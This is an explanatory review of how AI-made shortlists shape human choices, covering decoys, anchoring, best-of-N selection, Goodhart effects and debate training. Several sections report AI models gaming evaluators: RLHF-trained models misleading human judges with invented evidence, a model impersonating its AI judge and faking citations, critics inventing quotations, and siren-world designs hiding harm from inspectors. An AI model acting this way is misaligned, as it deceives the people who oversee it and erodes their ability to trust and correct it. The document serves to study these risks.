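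Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend £100 million, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. A fallback of £60 million is £40 million too low, so the voter will accept anything up to £140 million. If the fallback is £20 million, the voter will accept up to £180 million. The official gets more money when the fallback is worse, though the voter's wishes haven't changed.

If the person can refuse the AI's shortlist of five and take a fallback that they rank 30th out of 100, the AI can no longer get them to choose anything they like less than the fallback. This narrows the outcomes it can secure from the person's top 96 to their top 30. A fallback ranked 90th would narrow them only to the top 90, so the right to refuse would be worth very little.

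Letting people reject the whole list is a safeguard with little downside when they have a decent fallback. An employer can readvertise a job, and a tenant can stay another month in their current flat. The safeguard fails in emergencies. If a company's website is down, almost any repair is better than none, so an engineer will accept a poor one if the list contains nothing better. Asking for another list helps only if the next one is likely to be different and the person has time to wait for it.

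### What a good list should achieve

A good shortlist should do more than limit the AI's power. In *Shortlisting*, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) call for more research on the subject and consider what a good shortlist would do for a group of voters. Their opening example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents submit over 1,000 ideas for spending public money each cycle. Volunteers narrow these to around 20, and the city votes on those. If Cambridge had a single voter whose ranking the volunteers knew, they could get that voter to choose any of the voter's top 981 ideas out of 1,000.

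Elkind and colleagues' main proposal is a test called *recovery*. A list passes if the final decision meets a chosen standard, judged by the voters' preferences over the entire menu, including options left off the ballot. When one person is choosing one option, the most natural standard is that they get their favourite, so recovery means that their favourite is on the list.

A good shortlist is harder to make for a group, and the best options taken separately may not make the best list. Elkind and colleagues imagine four voters and five projects, A to E, which all cost the same. Each voter has a different first choice among A, B, C and D, and all four rank E second. The shortlist has room for four projects, and the city will then fund two. A list of A, B, C and D contains everyone's first choice, but whichever two the city funds, two voters get neither of their top two projects. If the list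 included E, the city could fund it and give every voter one of their top two.

A list can be bad even when it leads to the right winner. Elkind and colleagues argue that if a list leaves out a project that half the voters support, those voters may feel manipulated and stop taking part, even if the project would have lost anyway. A list for one person can have a similar flaw. If an AI lists the flat it thinks a tenant will like best alongside four obviously unsuitable ones, the list passes the recovery test when the AI is right, but leaves the tenant with nothing else worth considering when it is wrong.

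Real list-makers have to guess what people want, and AI could help them. Elkind and colleagues suggest borrowing a standard from computer science, that a method relying on predictions should perform very well if they are right and reasonably well however wrong they are. For example, a list could contain four random options and one from the AI. If the AI correctly predicts the person's favourite, the person gets it, and if the prediction is useless, the expected rank of their choice is still 20 out of 100 or better.

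They also suggest that voters who would never let machine learning count their votes might accept it for shortlisting, because current methods are informal and often opaque, and a well-documented algorithm could be more transparent. It could be, but voters would be wrong to accept it on the grounds that shortlisting matters less than voting, since with 1,000 proposals and 20 places, shortlisting removes 980 proposals before anyone votes.

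### Order and decoys

Everything so far assumes that people know what they like and pick the best option they see. Real people are easier to influence, so a list-maker may be able to steer them even when their favourite is on the list.

The order of a list can steer the choice people make from it. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a search engine to read about the candidates, and the experimenters changed only the order of the results. Rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. Participants could still find all the less favourable pages by scrolling down, so the results were not a shortlist.

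The order of a list can change which options people look at or what they think of them. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) separated the two effects using data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. In that setting, order affected attention and had little effect on judgement.

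A person who carefully reads all five options on a short list should be less sensitive to order than someone looking at a page of 30 hotels. But an AI's ranking may carry more authority than a position on a travel site, especially if the person knows that the AI puts its top choice first. The ranking would then influence the person's judgement even after they had read every option. This effect, called *anchoring*, would reduce how much their judgement adds to the pair's accuracy.

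Psychologists use "anchoring" more broadly, for the influence of any starting information. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), tested this broader kind with 400 people recruited online. Participants turned two dials to find the highest-scoring of 576 combinations, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. Half of them saw the best possible score at the start. The task also presented scores to some as gains and to others as losses. Both differences affected how people worked with the helper. Some participants, particularly those trying to reduce losses, relied on it too much and got worse results.

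In the experiment, the person and the AI searched together, so it didn't test a shortlist or advice on visible options. But it suggests that how a task is presented can affect how much people trust an AI's help, even when the AI behaves the same way. A designer who tests a shortlist with one presentation therefore can't assume that people will use it equally well with another.

A *decoy* is an option that nobody is meant to choose, included to make a similar but better option look attractive. In a demonstration from *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely offered 100 students subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only for $59, print only for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print only, and 84 chose both. When Ariely removed the print-only offer for another group, 32 percent chose both and the rest chose online only.

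With a decoy, the AI might list the cheaper subscription and still sell the expensive one, whereas in the securing result it had to keep anything better than the target off the list. The decoy result also violates contraction consistency for the group as a whole, because removing an offer that nobody wanted changed the most popular choice.

It is less clear how well decoys work outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found in *The Limits of Attraction* that decoys worked when people compared options by numbers, but that the effect usually disappeared when they saw pictures or tasted the products. Decoys may therefore have little effect on someone viewing flats in person, but someone comparing an AI's five suggestions in a table of prices and scores is in the kind of situation where they have worked best. None of these studies used lists written by an AI, though, so the size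 of the effect there is a guess.

### Experiments in hiring

Experiments on hiring resemble the court cases more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers matched the applicants' qualifications and used names and affiliations to signal race. Without the AI, or with an AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

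Participants could see the applicants the AI hadn't recommended and were free to choose them, but mostly didn't. Even some participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant followed its bias in certain conditions. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotypes.

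The 90 percent figure probably overstates the effect in ordinary recruitment. Because the applicants were about equally qualified, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and a recruiter with a clear favourite might resist more. But it suggests that many people won't go outside an advisory list, even when the other applicants are on the same screen. A strict list that left out a whole group would raise the figure to 100 percent, whatever the recruiter thought.

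In a field experiment closer to a true shortlist, *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary CV screening or a structured video interview run by an AI. Applicants who got through either screen then had the same final interview with a person who didn't know which screen they had been through. About 53 percent of those screened by the AI passed the final interview, compared with about 29 percent of those screened by CV.

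An AI filter can give people a much better list to choose from, since in the experiment it sent interviewers stronger applicants than CV screening did. But the interviewers judged each applicant separately instead of picking one from a list. They also never met the applicants who were screened out, so the experiment doesn't show how many strong applicants the AI rejected.

The cleanest tests of strict lists are still the classification experiments, where researchers can check every pick against the correct label and set the list's length so that it seldom omits that label. Hiring has no correct label to check picks against. To measure how much a shortlist steers recruiters, researchers would have to let some recruiters choose from the full pool, give comparable recruiters a shortlist from the same pool, and vary which applicants the shortlist omits.

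## Options optimised to look good to the chooser

A person who reads every option carefully can ignore the order of the list and recognise a decoy, but it is harder to correct for the search that produced the list. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 versions of a program, predicts how much a programmer will like each one, and shows her the top five. If the predictions are accurate, she picks the version she would have picked after reading all 1,000. But she can judge a program only by what she notices. The agent has in effect searched 1,000 programs for the one that will impress her most, and that program may have a fault she won't notice.

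### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes an extreme form of this danger. People ask a superintelligent AI to design whole future worlds, inspect the designs, and choose one to bring about. The argument has five steps.

1. A world is far more complicated than any inspection of it. Inspectors bring their values, their yardsticks and clever ways of finding out what is really going on, but all of these together are simple compared with a world.
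2. Some designs will therefore pass the inspection and still be terrible. A hostile AI could produce one even if its makers forced it to be honest and left it free only to choose which designs to show.
3. Such designs are possible whether or not anyone sets out to make them, so a search through all possible worlds will come across them without any hostile AI.
4. The search ranks designs by how well they do in the inspection. A design that puts everything into doing well there will outrank one that puts most of its effort into being a good place to live.
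5. The design at the top is therefore unlikely to be one of the really good ones, and may be terrible.

A *siren world* is bad by design, and its designer has hidden the badness. A *marketing world* ranks first because everything in it helps to win over the inspector. It hides nothing in particular, but it may be bad because the search didn't select for being good. Among flats to rent, a siren would be a swindler's listing for a flat that belongs to somebody else. A marketing flat would be one whose landlord spent a £5,000 budget on paint and photographs instead of the wiring. This landlord may mean no harm, but sorting a thousand flats by how good they look at a viewing will put flats like this near the top.

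Extra checks don't remove the problem. If people add an automated test before the human inspection, the search will favour designs that pass the test and also look good to the inspector.

### Why the top-rated option is riskier

Armstrong thinks siren and marketing worlds are much rarer than good ones. They are dangerous because they come first in the ranking, so he recommends choosing at random among the designs people would call good enough.

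Suppose one plan in a hundred is good enough, and one in a million is a siren, a bad plan that looks better than any good one. If an AI searches 1,000 plans, it will almost certainly find a good one and has only a one in 1,000 chance of also finding a siren. If it searches ten million, it will almost certainly find a siren, and a person who takes the top-rated plan will get it. A person who picks at random among the plans that look good enough will get a siren about once in 10,000 times, however many plans the AI searches. Taking the first plan that looks good enough gives the same odds with less work. A commenter suggested this last method, and Armstrong agreed it was better than the post's idea of ranking a limited number of random worlds.

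Another commenter objected that the top-rated world is still the best bet. They argued that if the inspection is our best estimate of what is good, the world it rates highest may not be the best, but we have no reason to expect it to be worse than a random world with a lower rating. Armstrong answered that making a world look good uses resources that could have made it good, much as the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

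A third objection was that the things people value tend to come together. An engineer who designs a car for speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic without being told to, and a society with good education and fairly shared wealth will probably have little crime. This seems right when the AI optimises for those goods themselves. But a marketing world scores well on their appearance, which an AI can produce directly if it controls how the inhabitants behave.

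Paul Christiano, whose proposal for defining what is good had partly prompted the post, questioned why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation would mean that people had more or less worked out how to specify human values.

Choosing a good-enough option works only if bad options are rare among those that pass. In the discussion, Armstrong conceded that if a hostile AI supplies the candidates, settling for good enough is no safer than taking the best, and probably less safe. Another commenter pointed out that the approach could fail even without a hostile AI, because worlds run by an AI whose makers got its goals slightly wrong might be common, and many of them might look excellent.

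### The best-looking of N options

The disagreement about the best bet turns on how the chooser's errors behave, and a simple model shows how. Let V be an option's true value and X the chooser's error in judging it, so that the option looks worth U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value and error then contribute equally to how good an option looks, so on average half of the impression is real:

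E[V | U] = U/2

The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution has an average value m, which is 1.54 when N is 10 and 3.24 when N is 1,000. Because U has a standard deviation of √2, the best-looking of N options appears to be worth √2 × m on average, but its true value averages half that.

| Options searched | Best-looking option looks worth | It is really worth | Truly best option is worth |
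|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search helps here, as the commenter expected. It also makes the person more disappointed, since the gap between how good the chosen option looks and how good it is grows from 1.09 to 2.29. Comparing the options on the shortlist doesn't reveal the gap, because they were all selected for looking good. If the agent shows the programmer the five best-looking of 1,000 programs, even the fifth looks worth about 3.7 but is worth about 1.8.

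Better judgement can replace a good deal of search. If the errors have a standard deviation of s instead of 1, the pick is worth m/√(1 + s²). Halving s to 0.5 raises the value of the best-looking of ten options from 1.09 to 1.38. With s still at 1, the agent would have to search about 24 options to do as well.

### Errors with heavy tails

The model is reassuring because normal distributions produce few extreme errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied picking at random among options that look worth at least t, as t keeps rising. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, they proved that the average true value of the chosen option falls back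 to the average across all options. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen option grows without limit.

If the chooser's errors are normally distributed, an option that looks extremely good most likely has both a high value and a high error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely looks good because of a single enormous error, which gives no information about its value.

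A small change to the model has a similar effect. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a quirk that makes it look 10 to 1,000 points better without changing its true value. Whenever the search finds programs with such a quirk, the best-looking program will be one of them.

| Options searched | Chance of finding a quirk | Average true value of the best-looking option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
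| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Language models show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small model write up to 512 answers to each question, while a second model scored the answers and selected the best. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks outside mathematics, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

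This pattern isn't inevitable. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality can also keep rising as selection gets stronger, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. When Kwa and colleagues tested two scoring models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But they warn that the errors probably aren't independent of true value and that later scoring models may have heavier tails.

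If errors in judging the options are independent of their value, the person can at worst end up with an average option and gain nothing from the search. The person will do worse than average only if the errors tend to favour low-value options, as they do when making an option look good uses resources that could have improved it. Suppose each £1,000 that a landlord spends on repairs adds one point to a flat's value and one to its appearance, while each £1,000 spent on paint adds two points to its appearance and none to its value. Spending £5,000 on repairs adds five points to both, while spending it on paint adds ten points to appearance and none to value, so a tenant who picks the best-looking flat will do worse than one who picks at random. Armstrong's argument about effort depends on a link of this kind between errors and low value, and the strength of that link will vary with the kind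 of decision.

### Training that rewards approval

An AI can learn to impress people before it writes any list. Training a model on people's picks or ratings, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is itself a search for ways of answering that win approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected human judges' approval of a model's outputs. The judges had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to check each solution to a programming problem. They could run the programs and write their own tests. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for answers, depending on the scoring model used in training, and by 14.3 points for programs, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

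People also became worse at spotting mistakes. With one of the scoring models, they approved 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it. For wrong programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model sometimes invented evidence or cited only the evidence that supported its answer. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues hadn't set out to train a deceptive model. A method that was almost perfect at detecting a deliberately planted flaw did no better than chance here.

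The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the judges had limited time. But many people who choose from a shortlist also have limited time, and a plan for a factory would take longer to check than a short program.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48 percent increase. In a test where it advised shoppers, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements).

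In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a clearer experiment on a more capable model. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the model's accuracy began to fall. The model learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems faulty, and to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers impersonated the judge in this way. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

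When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparing the options on a shortlist may help a person find the better of two honest plans, but it also seems to give a persuasive plan another way to be chosen.

Citations can make an answer look reliable. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to openly available models from before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after. A simple scoring model that looked only at surface features scored the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited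 more. Naboulsi still concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the post-trained models may just have been better at following requests for citations, and the additional invented citations were not concentrated where the incentive to invent them should have been strongest.

A model can also mislead because someone tells it to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. So true arguments from a capable model aren't reliably more persuasive than false ones. But telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and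 GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

These newer results make it likely that optimising for approval still produces persuasive errors, at least when the judge is weaker than the model. They are less direct evidence than the 2024 experiment, since none measures whether people make more mistakes when judging a current model after its training. The strongest result comes from an AI judge, and people may resist a solution written as if by its own examiner, though they may not resist subtler methods.

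### Searching less or settling for good enough

The most direct defence is to search less. In the example with quirks, it is best to stop between 100 and 200 programs. But the programmer can't see this point, because the best-looking program keeps looking better long after its true value has started to fall. Finding the point requires a sample of cases where someone can check the real quality. Limiting the search also works only if good options are common enough to turn up before misleading ones.

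Armstrong also suggested limiting the search to the results of a few real decisions that people have reason to think matter. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible futures, which is too few to be likely to contain a marketing world by accident. This works only if none of the decisions brings in an AI that is trying to pass the inspection. A commenter doubted that anyone could guarantee this, since even buying shares in a small company might lead years later to a powerful AI with a reason to make that future look attractive.

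The risk of settling for an option that looks good enough depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, about 1 percent of the programs that look worth at least 2 have the quirk. The share rises to 30 percent at a threshold of 4 and 99 percent at a threshold of 6. The theorem about heavy tails covers this kind of rule, so a person who accepts only extraordinary-looking options gets little protection from choosing among them at random.

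A low bar gives worse results when there are no quirks. A random program that looks worth at least 2 is then really worth 1.32 on average, compared with 2.29 for the best-looking of 1,000. As a compromise, the agent can draw five programs at random from those above the bar and let the programmer pick. With quirks included, her pick is worth about 1.6 on average, however many programs the agent has written. That is much better than the zero she gets from the best-looking of 10,000, and she still makes a real choice. This assumes that the agent draws the five honestly.

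Yu and colleagues tried a different remedy: marking down answers that looked unlike the model's typical ones. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy then fell 1.5 points from its peak instead of 7.7. On the tasks from outside mathematics, it fell 7.5 points instead of 15.6, although the method had learned only from school mathematics which answers were typical. The method assumes that strange answers are more likely to be misleading than brilliant. That is sensible for school mathematics, but it would count against an original plan for a factory.

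### Varied generators and AI critics

Drexler's open agency model relies on varied planners and independent critics. Varied planners help if at least one produces a good plan and the person can recognise it. Even if an honest model puts the person's favourite on the list, that plan must compete with plans from models trained to impress. If all the planners were trained on human approval, they may have learned to exploit the same human weaknesses, even if different companies built them.

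Critics are meant to reduce the person's errors instead. Suppose the programmer relies on the average of four critics, each with errors as large as her own. If their errors are independent, the average has half the error of a single critic, and the best-looking of ten programs is worth 1.38 instead of 1.09. If half the variance of each critic's error is common to all of them, the figure is only 1.21, and adding critics cannot raise it above 1.26. Critics trained on the same data could easily share that much of their error.

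Experiments with critics have had mixed results. In an early success, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debate training. Kenton and colleagues trained their model to play both the solver and a critic that gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3 percent.

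But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal by the solver kept the judge more reliable. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no help. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

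Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both used mathematics problems, where an objection is either right or wrong. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. Critics might then make matters worse, since the person would have to judge two persuasive arguments instead of one.

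*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified two conditions for a critic to help on coding and logic tasks. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of taking the critic's word for it. Where critics didn't help, their ability was about the same as the judge's, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a busy person choosing among five plans could get one short objection to each from a capable critic, provided the objection is specific enough to check and the person checks it.

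## When the person and the AI together choose better than either alone

A shortlist takes some control away from the person, which is easier to accept if the final choices improve. The best result is *complementarity*, where the person and the AI together choose better than either does alone. If a person finds the best option 75 percent of the time, an AI 85 percent, and the two together 80 percent, working together helps the person, but letting the AI decide alone would be better.

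### Two noisy rankings

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) uses a simple model to study when a person and an AI choose better together than either would alone. Each ranks n options, x₁ to xₙ, where x₁ is truly the best. The AI shows its top k, and the person can pick only from those, taking the one they rank highest. This is a strict list under a top-k rule, but both parties now want the same option and make mistakes in ranking.

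Their mistakes follow the *Mallows model*, a standard description of noisy rankings:

P(π) = exp(−φ · d(π*, π)) / Z

Here π* is the true order, and d counts the pairs of options that the ranking π orders differently from π*. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter φ measures accuracy. When φ is 0, every ranking is equally likely, and as it grows, rankings with many reversed pairs become rare.

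With three options and φ = 1 for both parties, each party has a 48.6 percent chance of ranking them correctly and a 17.9 percent chance of ranking them x₁, x₃, x₂. Only these two rankings put the best option, x₁, first, so either party alone chooses it 66.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the AI lists its top two options and the person picks one, with each party's errors independent of the other's.

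| Option the AI leaves out | How often | Chance the person then picks x₁ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| x₂ | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| x₁ | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |

The pair chooses x₁ 69.3 percent of the time, almost three percentage points more than either party alone. The AI sometimes leaves the best option off the shortlist, but more often it removes a worse one that the person might have picked.

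### Why a list of two helps

In a *good event*, the pair picks x₁ but the AI alone would have missed it. In a *bad event*, the pair misses x₁ but the AI alone would have picked it. The pair does better than the AI alone if the total probability of good events is higher than that of bad events.

Donahue and colleagues show that good and bad events match up one to one. In a good event, the AI wrongly ranks some option first. Swapping that option with x₁ in both rankings produces the matching bad event.

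| | AI's ranking | Person's ranking | Shortlist | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good event | x₃, x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₃, x₁ | x₁ |
| Matching bad event | x₁, x₃, x₂ | x₃, x₂, x₁ | x₁, x₃ | x₃ |

In this good event, the AI reverses two pairs and the person reverses none. In the bad event, the AI reverses one pair and the person reverses all three. The bad event has two more reversals in total, so when φ = 1 the good event is e² (about 7.4) times as likely.

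With a list of two, the AI ranks x₁ second in every good event, so the swap corrects exactly one pair in its ranking. In the person's ranking, the swap moves x₁ down and misorders at least one more pair than it corrects. If the two parties are equally accurate, a bad event is therefore never more likely than the good event it matches, and some are less likely. This proves that a list of two strictly improves on either party alone when there are more than two options and the parties' errors are independent.

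The proof doesn't extend to longer lists, because in those the AI may have ranked x₁ third or lower, and the swap can correct several pairs in its ranking at once.

### When the person follows the AI's order

Anchoring, the pull of the AI's ordering on the person's judgement, undoes this result. In the model, a weight w between 0 and 1 measures how strong the pull is. The person's rankings now cluster around a mixture of the true order and the AI's ranking πᵃ, so the distance in the formula becomes

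(1 − w) · d(π*, π) + w · d(πᵃ, π)

At w = 1, the person treats the AI's order as the truth and adds their own errors to it. In the example with three options, they pick the AI's first choice 73.1 percent of the time and its second choice 26.9 percent of the time. The AI ranks x₁ first 66.5 percent of the time and second 24.5 percent of the time, so the pair finds it with probability

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552

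That is 11 points worse than letting the AI choose. Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored person always makes the result worse than the AI's own pick, however accurate either one is and however many options the AI lists. The proof uses the same swap. Because the person's errors are now relative to the AI's order, swapping two options in both rankings doesn't change how likely the person's ranking is. It always makes the AI's ranking more likely, so every bad event is more likely than the good event it matches.

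Fairly weak anchoring is enough to remove the benefit. In the same example, either party alone would find x₁ 66.5 percent of the time, while the pair finds it 66.8 percent of the time at w = 0.2 and 66.1 percent at w = 0.25. In simulations with five options, the pair likewise did better only when anchoring was weak or the list was short.

A designer could shuffle the list to keep the person from anchoring on the AI's order, or ask for the person's own view before showing the list. Neither measure helps if the person and the AI make the same mistakes for another reason, such as relying on the same faulty records. Donahue and colleagues treat shared information as another way the two rankings can become correlated.

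### What happens as the AI improves

For three options and a list of two, Donahue and colleagues prove that the more accurate party should always make the final choice. (The lemma as printed has the roles reversed, but the proof is clear.) Suppose one party finds x₁ 66.5 percent of the time alone and the other 86.7 percent (φ = 2). The pair finds x₁ 82.3 percent of the time if the more accurate party chooses, but only 73.3 percent if that party writes the list instead. A better list-maker can only make it more likely that x₁ is on the list, and it usually is already.

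In both arrangements, the better party would have done better still by working alone. For a person who finds x₁ 66.5 percent of the time, the formulas in the paper give these results with a list of two:

| AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|
| 58.7% | 66.5% |
| 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 86.7% | 73.3% |
| 100% | 73.1% |

The pair beats both parties only if the AI's own accuracy lies between 58.7 and 70.4 percent. So the AI can be nearly eight points worse than this person and still help, but once it is four points better, it should work alone. The upper margin shrinks as people get better. Someone who is right 86.7 percent of the time can improve the results of an AI that is right up to 87.9 percent of the time, and for someone who is right 95.0 percent of the time, the limit is 95.2 percent. Simulations with ten options and a different model of errors showed the same lopsided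 pattern.

The pair's accuracy levels off because the person always has to choose between two options and can choose the wrong one even when the AI is perfect. As AI systems improve, choosing from a list of fixed length will therefore become less accurate than letting the AI decide alone. People might still accept lower accuracy to keep their authority over the decision, or because they doubt that the AI's goals match theirs. The model can't be used to judge whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, since it assumes that the person and the AI are looking for the same option.

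People who have information that the AI lacks should also rely less on that information as the AI improves. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, studied an employer who sees a full ranking of candidates and also knows which of them already have jobs. One candidate is a star, and stars are more likely to be employed. Suppose that learning that one candidate is employed and another isn't triples the odds that the star is the employed one rather than the other, and that employed candidates are no harder to hire. If the ranking puts the star first 40 percent of the time, second 25 percent, third 15 percent and fourth 10 percent, the employer should pass over an unemployed candidate in first place for an employed one as far down as third. With a better ranking that puts the star first 60 percent of the time, second 22 percent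 and third 10 percent, the employer should go no further than second. The paper proves that a more accurate ranking never makes it worth looking further down.

### An AI that makes different mistakes

In the table, the pair's accuracy falls from 73.3 to 73.1 percent when the AI becomes perfect. A perfect AI always lists x₁ and x₂, the two options the person finds hardest to tell apart. An AI that makes a few mistakes sometimes lists x₁ and x₃ instead, and the person is then right 84.4 percent of the time.

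Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. They compared AIs whose true rankings agree with the person's to different degrees, and showed that a misaligned AI can help a person more than an aligned one. In their example, Alice prefers three routes in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, but one time in ten she mistakenly puts x₂ first. If a route planner always offers her only x₁ and x₃, she can't make that mistake, so she gets her favourite route every time instead of nine times in ten.

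Pairing the best option with a much worse one works best when only the best option has any value. Suppose the three options in the earlier example are worth 10, 9 and 0. A list of x₁ and x₂ then gives the person 9.7 on average, because choosing x₂ by mistake loses only 1, while a list of x₁ and x₃ gives them 8.4. So an AI that paired a good plan with a terrible one to make the choice easier would risk the person occasionally choosing the terrible one. Song and colleagues add the condition that mistakes must not lose too much value.

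They also consider one AI that serves many people with different tastes. The AI that gives people the most total benefit has no randomness in its lists. But in some cases, only an AI with some randomness makes every person better off than they would be choosing alone, presumably because a fixed list leaves out the same people's favourites every time.

### Lists with a guarantee

With a top-k list, the person has to choose among k options however confident the AI is. *Prediction sets* avoid this by varying in length. They come from classification, where a model called a classifier gives each possible label a probability. The set contains every label that is plausible enough, and *conformal calibration* determines how plausible a label must be to be included.

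The designer takes some cases with known labels that the classifier didn't train on. For each case, they record a score for how badly the correct label fits, often 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it. With 999 cases and a target of 95 percent, they use the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new case, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9, it lists every label with a probability of at least 10 percent.

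If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the list includes the correct label. In general, with m known cases and a permitted error rate of α, the chance that the list includes the correct label is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

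With this common way of scoring, a prediction set is a fixed-standard rule. It includes every label whose score clears a bar, and the bar is set so that the correct label clears it 95 percent of the time. The list might have one label for an easy photograph and six for a blurred one. To avoid empty lists, the system can always include the most likely label.

The 95 percent guarantee is an average over all cases, so the lists for an unusual group of cases may omit the correct label much more often. The guarantee also requires past cases with known answers, which a factory planner wouldn't have. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has properly defined how a person should make the best use of such a list. From a list of four labels with a 95 percent guarantee, a doctor can't tell which label is most likely, or whether this patient is among the 5 percent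 whose lists omit the correct one.

Varying the length of the shortlist seems to help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a pre-registered randomised trial, compared conformal sets, whose length varies, with fixed-size sets designed to include the correct answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets.

### The image-labelling study

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, reports the largest test of strict lists, in which 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about what noisy photographs showed. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time, and the classifier 84.8 percent.

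The system built its lists by conformal calibration, with a tunable target for how often they include the correct label. A list that almost always includes it may be too long to help much, while a very short one often omits it. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found the best target from people's actual picks instead of a theory of how people choose. They reduced the data they needed by assuming that someone who finds the correct label on a long list would also find it on a shorter one that includes it.

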